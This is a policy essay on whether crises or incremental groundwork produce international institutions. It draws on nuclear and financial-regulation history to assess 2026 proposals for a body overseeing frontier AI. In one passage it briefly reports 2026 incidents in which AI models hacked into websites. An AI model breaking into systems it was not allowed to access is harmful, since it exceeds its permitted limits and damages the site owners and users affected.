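In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. World War II had ended less than six months earlier, and only the United States had the bomb. If crises make it easier to create bold institutions, this should have been an especially good time to create one.

Advisers to the US government, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, took about two months to design an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. They doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, any national plant would be a clear sign of cheating.

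The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons, then work out the controls, and keep the veto.

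Both proposed sequences left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign officials while the United States still had its bombs. The United States would have had to give up those bombs under Gromyko's before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

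The episode counts against waiting for a crisis to make governments more willing to compromise. Ten months after Hiroshima, the two governments whose agreement mattered already had incompatible demands. An AI deal between the United States and China would raise the same dispute over which step comes first. The leading country will want to see inspections work before it stops training, while its rival will not want to admit inspectors as long as the leader keeps the better models.

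President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. By then both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons. He proposed an agency to which governments would contribute some nuclear material for peaceful uses such as power and medicine, without having to give up any weapons. Western suppliers of uranium and nuclear technology began drafting the agency's statute, the Soviet Union joined the negotiations in 1956, and 81 countries approved the text that October. The agency, the IAEA, came into existence on 29 July 1957.

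For several years the agency was a disappointment. Governments contributed little material, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The agency could inspect only its own projects and any facilities that states chose to submit. But it hired inspectors and wrote procedures for them, and in the 1960s the United States began to hand over inspections it had been conducting under its own supply agreements.

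Two events then changed what governments wanted. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how easily a nuclear war could start, and China's first nuclear test two years later suggested that many more countries might soon have the bomb. Ireland had been campaigning at the UN since 1958 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which had been largely optional until then.

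The negotiators could assign this job to the IAEA because the agency already existed. Creating a new inspectorate would have required them to settle its board, budget and procedures during a dispute about who could keep nuclear weapons.

This history gives incrementalists only limited support, because the gradual route led to a different and weaker institution than the 1946 plan proposed. The agency never acquired anything like the powers in that plan, and the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons. The treaty also took effect almost 24 years after Baruch's speech, by which time four more countries had tested a bomb.

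Some early steps also did harm. Atoms for Peace encouraged suppliers to spread nuclear technology before strong safeguards existed. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. An AI body would run a similar risk if it attracted members by offering them advanced models before it could control how the models were used.

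### From the Financial Stability Forum to the Financial Stability Board

Finance offers a faster example with lower stakes. In 1997 and 1998 a currency crisis spread from Thailand through much of Asia, Russia defaulted, and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, how regulators could cooperate better. He advised against sweeping institutional changes and suggested a forum, which first met in April 1999 as the Financial Stability Forum. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and soon added a few other financial centres, including Hong Kong and Singapore.

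The Forum had a small secretariat, no legal powers, and no seats for China, India or Brazil. It did not prevent the next crisis, but when credit markets froze in 2007, the G7 could refer the problem to an existing body. In April 2008 the Forum published 67 recommendations on matters such as bank capital and credit ratings.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. In November, the leaders of the G20 countries met for the first time and called for the Financial Stability Forum to take in more emerging economies. On 2 April 2009, they turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a wider mandate and all the G20 countries as members. Members agreed to undergo peer reviews. In 2011, the Board published a list of 29 banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and regulators required such banks to hold extra capital.

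The G20 could act so quickly mainly because of the Forum's earlier work. The staff, the working methods and a long list of reforms already existed, so leaders needed to agree only on new members and a broader mandate. The crisis created the political will to admit China and the other large emerging economies, which the G7 had left out for ten years.

It is debatable whether the Financial Stability Board is a central body, because it cannot fine a bank or overrule a national regulator, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Even the worst financial crisis since the 1930s did not persuade governments to give it such powers. A sceptic could argue that its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, made it easier for leaders to avoid a bolder reform, since they could expand an existing body and announce that they had acted. This is a real drawback of starting with a weaker body, though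 there is little sign that the G20 would otherwise have created a global bank regulator.

### What the crises and the groundwork contributed

| Attempt | Crisis or fear behind it | Groundwork available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | A design about three months old | No institution |
| 1957 | Thermonuclear weapons | The failed talks; suppliers with material to offer | An agency with largely optional inspections |
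| 1968–70 | Cuban missile crisis; China's first test | Inspectors, procedures and a UN campaign | Compulsory inspections for most members |
| 1999 | Asian and Russian financial crises | Existing committees of regulators | A forum without powers |
| 2009 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | The Forum, its staff and 67 recommendations | More members and a wider mandate, but no legal powers |

In both histories, governments made their largest advance when a crisis struck and an institution already existed. Five cases cannot prove a rule, and other examples could lead to a different answer. The UN itself was new in 1945, although its founders could learn from the League of Nations.

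The two strategies are therefore less opposed than they look. A small body can prepare for a founding moment by hiring staff, comparing tests and drafting rules that governments would reject today, and it can be of some use even if the moment never comes.

Preparation matters more for AI because the warning may not come first. Suppose a frightening but survivable incident arrives at an average rate of w per year, and a catastrophe at a rate of c per year, independently of each other. The chance that the survivable incident comes first is

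w / (w + c).

If w is 0.2 and c is 0.02, the chance that a warning incident comes before a catastrophe is about 91%. Suppose governments would have a 60% chance of creating an effective body after such an incident if they had prepared for it, and a 20% chance if they had not. The chance of getting an effective body before a catastrophe is then about 55% with preparation and 18% without it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate two weaknesses in waiting for a crisis. The catastrophe comes first in 9% of cases, and even when the warning comes first, unprepared governments will probably fail to create an effective body.

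A crisis can also make governments less cooperative, for instance if China mistook an accident involving an American AI system for an attack. In finance, every government wanted the banks to survive, and none had to give up a military advantage to agree to the reforms.

The AI incidents of 2026 were a mild test of whether a crisis can lead to a central body. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from nearly 50 in 2025. He attributed the concern to AI models that had hacked into websites. The attention produced several proposals for new institutions within ten weeks, but none has been created so far.

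### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The best-supported proposal for a new institution came from Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. They published it on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The text appears in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and contains three requests:

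1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

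The third request is cautiously worded. Governments that explore an idea can decide against it. An institution that enables verification might send its own inspectors to data centres, or might only keep a register that national inspectors use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not specify the thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime. This vagueness helped the sponsors collect signatures quickly, but signatories may have different institutions in mind as a result.

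The original list of supporters has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number at 21 countries by the next day. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* gives Gill's count in late November as 32 states and the Commission.

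The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that Italy and Poland were missing too. Macron then launched the Paris call on 9 November with Stubb's support, and Britain's prime minister joined the online meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The two calls overlap in substance, though the Finnish-Norwegian one also raises the possibility of a new institution.

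The two founders have not decided where to place such an institution. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre also hoped that the G7 and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

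The choice of venue will largely decide who has influence. China is not in the G7. The UN includes nearly every country, but the Trump administration distrusts it. The G20 includes both the United States and China but leaves out most of the countries that the result would affect.

The follow-up took place online on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part. Cotidianul, citing the Norwegian government, reports that experts from interested countries will next study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. A month after asking governments to explore an institution, the sponsors had arranged for experts to study the question. This is normal in diplomacy but slow, and neither account mentions a deadline for the experts.

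### Canada's technology stability board

Canada signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and is also promoting its own proposal. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, said in mid-September that a similar global "technology stability" body would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G20 countries that week and with the G7 on 22 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before release.

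That would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations but does not examine individual banks before they sell a product. A board that evaluated models would need testers, computing power, secure buildings and a right of access. Canada could probably create a copy of the Financial Stability Board quickly from existing officials. But if it wants a testing agency, the comparison is misleading, and the AI safety institutes would be a better starting point.

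Accounts of Canada's proposal include no list of members, and the board may never exist. According to Global News (2026), Solomon said on 3 December that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", but when reporters asked whether the body was confirmed, he said only that Canada was working with its allies. Days earlier, an apparent attack on Canadian government systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organizations, and Solomon blamed AI for increasing the pace of such attacks. The attack may help his case in Canada, but it is less clear that it will persuade the United States, whose developers the board would have to test.

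The roughly 400 scientists who wrote in October asked for a narrower body, limited to containment standards and an incident registry. Of this autumn's proposals, theirs has the most clearly defined technical task. But scientists can only recommend a body, and a government would have to take up their proposal before negotiations could begin. The experts working on the Finnish-Norwegian call could take it up, since the call's second request already includes incident reports.

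### The Bridgetown request

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he had already asked for such a framework in his September speech to the General Assembly, so the deadline was the main addition.

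According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply these on their own. Gill said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres, too, rejected a single model for everyone and spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from incidents, according to WAM (2026).

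Bridgetown was therefore an incremental proposal, although the word "oversight" makes it sound like a founding one. Oversight would need an institution to carry it out, and the accounts of the summit don't mention one. If governments agree on the framework without assigning that role, they will only have another set of principles.

The two hosts supported the request, and ministers from Finland and Norway were due to attend. The organizers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, but attending a meeting does not mean accepting its conclusions. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing and reported that the closing statement was a political appeal. The proposed fund to help poorer countries aims for initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the statement names no donors.

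Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to finish the framework. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is the obvious place to discuss a draft. The UN's scientific panel plans to publish a more comprehensive report alongside the Dialogue, according to iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. The first Dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty, and changing the Dialogue's purpose would need the agreement of governments that have so far preferred discussion.

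| Initiative | Supporters | Missing or uncommitted | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 32 states and the European Commission by late November | United States, China, Britain and France at launch | Expert talks on possible mechanisms |
| Technology stability board | Canada, in talks with G7 and G20 governments | No confirmed membership | Canada wants it soon but has given no date |
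| Scientists' letter | About 400 scientists | Needs a government to sponsor it | None fixed |
| Bridgetown framework | UN Secretary-General and Barbados | No known commitment from the United States or China | A framework by November 2027, with the Dialogue that year |

The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objects to this whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could enforce existing laws while negotiating an agreement, and stronger enforcement at home might make companies keener on a common international standard. But ministers have limited time, and a minister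 who has signed a global call for AI controls may feel less pressure to bring a difficult case against a company.

### Growing into a centre or hardening into a club

The late-2026 initiatives lack the powerful founding members that the two earlier bodies had, which should worry incrementalists. The IAEA began with the countries that had nuclear technology to offer, and the Financial Stability Forum began with the G7, which had most of the largest banks. Both later expanded to countries with less power over the problem. The coalition behind the Finnish-Norwegian call consists mainly of countries that use frontier AI but do not build it, so it would have to bring in the two governments that matter most. Many analysts doubt that a standard-setting body can have much effect without them, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays a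 Wall Street Journal report.

More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never did. Even without them, the treaty probably changed the way many armies fight. But it was fragile where a member faced a powerful outsider, and Finland left in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. A limit on frontier AI that bound only countries without frontier developers would be even weaker.

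A small AI body would therefore have to offer the United States and China something before they joined, and good evidence would probably be the most useful thing. If its members tested models carefully in many languages and kept reliable incident records, American companies and Chinese officials would want to see the results. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, five of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, were among the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call, so the coalition has some testers, but it still needs access to the models.

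American companies might help build a central body, because a developer that sells worldwide would rather pass one test than thirty. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Global banks wanted consistent rules for similar reasons, which made the Financial Stability Board's work easier.

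The founders could also list in the charter powers that the body does not yet have, such as ordering a repeat test or inspecting a data centre, and state what vote would activate each one. After a serious incident, members could then add powers by vote instead of negotiating a new treaty. A government that fears the later powers might refuse to join, so the list should probably be short. The founders should also plan for changes to board seats, since governments have been especially slow to make them.

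The same body could easily become a rival club if it admitted only countries with approved political values, punished outsiders before offering them a seat, or made members choose between it and the Chinese-led WAICO. China would then have good reason to develop its own tests and thresholds within WAICO, and a model that failed in one system could pass in the other. The Finnish-Norwegian coalition has not moved in that direction so far. Kenya and South Africa signed both its call and WAICO's founding agreement, and the call is open to any country's leader.

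Britain will have an opportunity to join these efforts when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 gave the Financial Stability Board its mandate, and in 2009 the American government wanted a stronger board because its own banks were failing. But in September 2026 the American government's science adviser told the UN that the speed of AI was no reason to constrain it with new structures of global governance. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can block such a structure there if it still holds that view in 2027.
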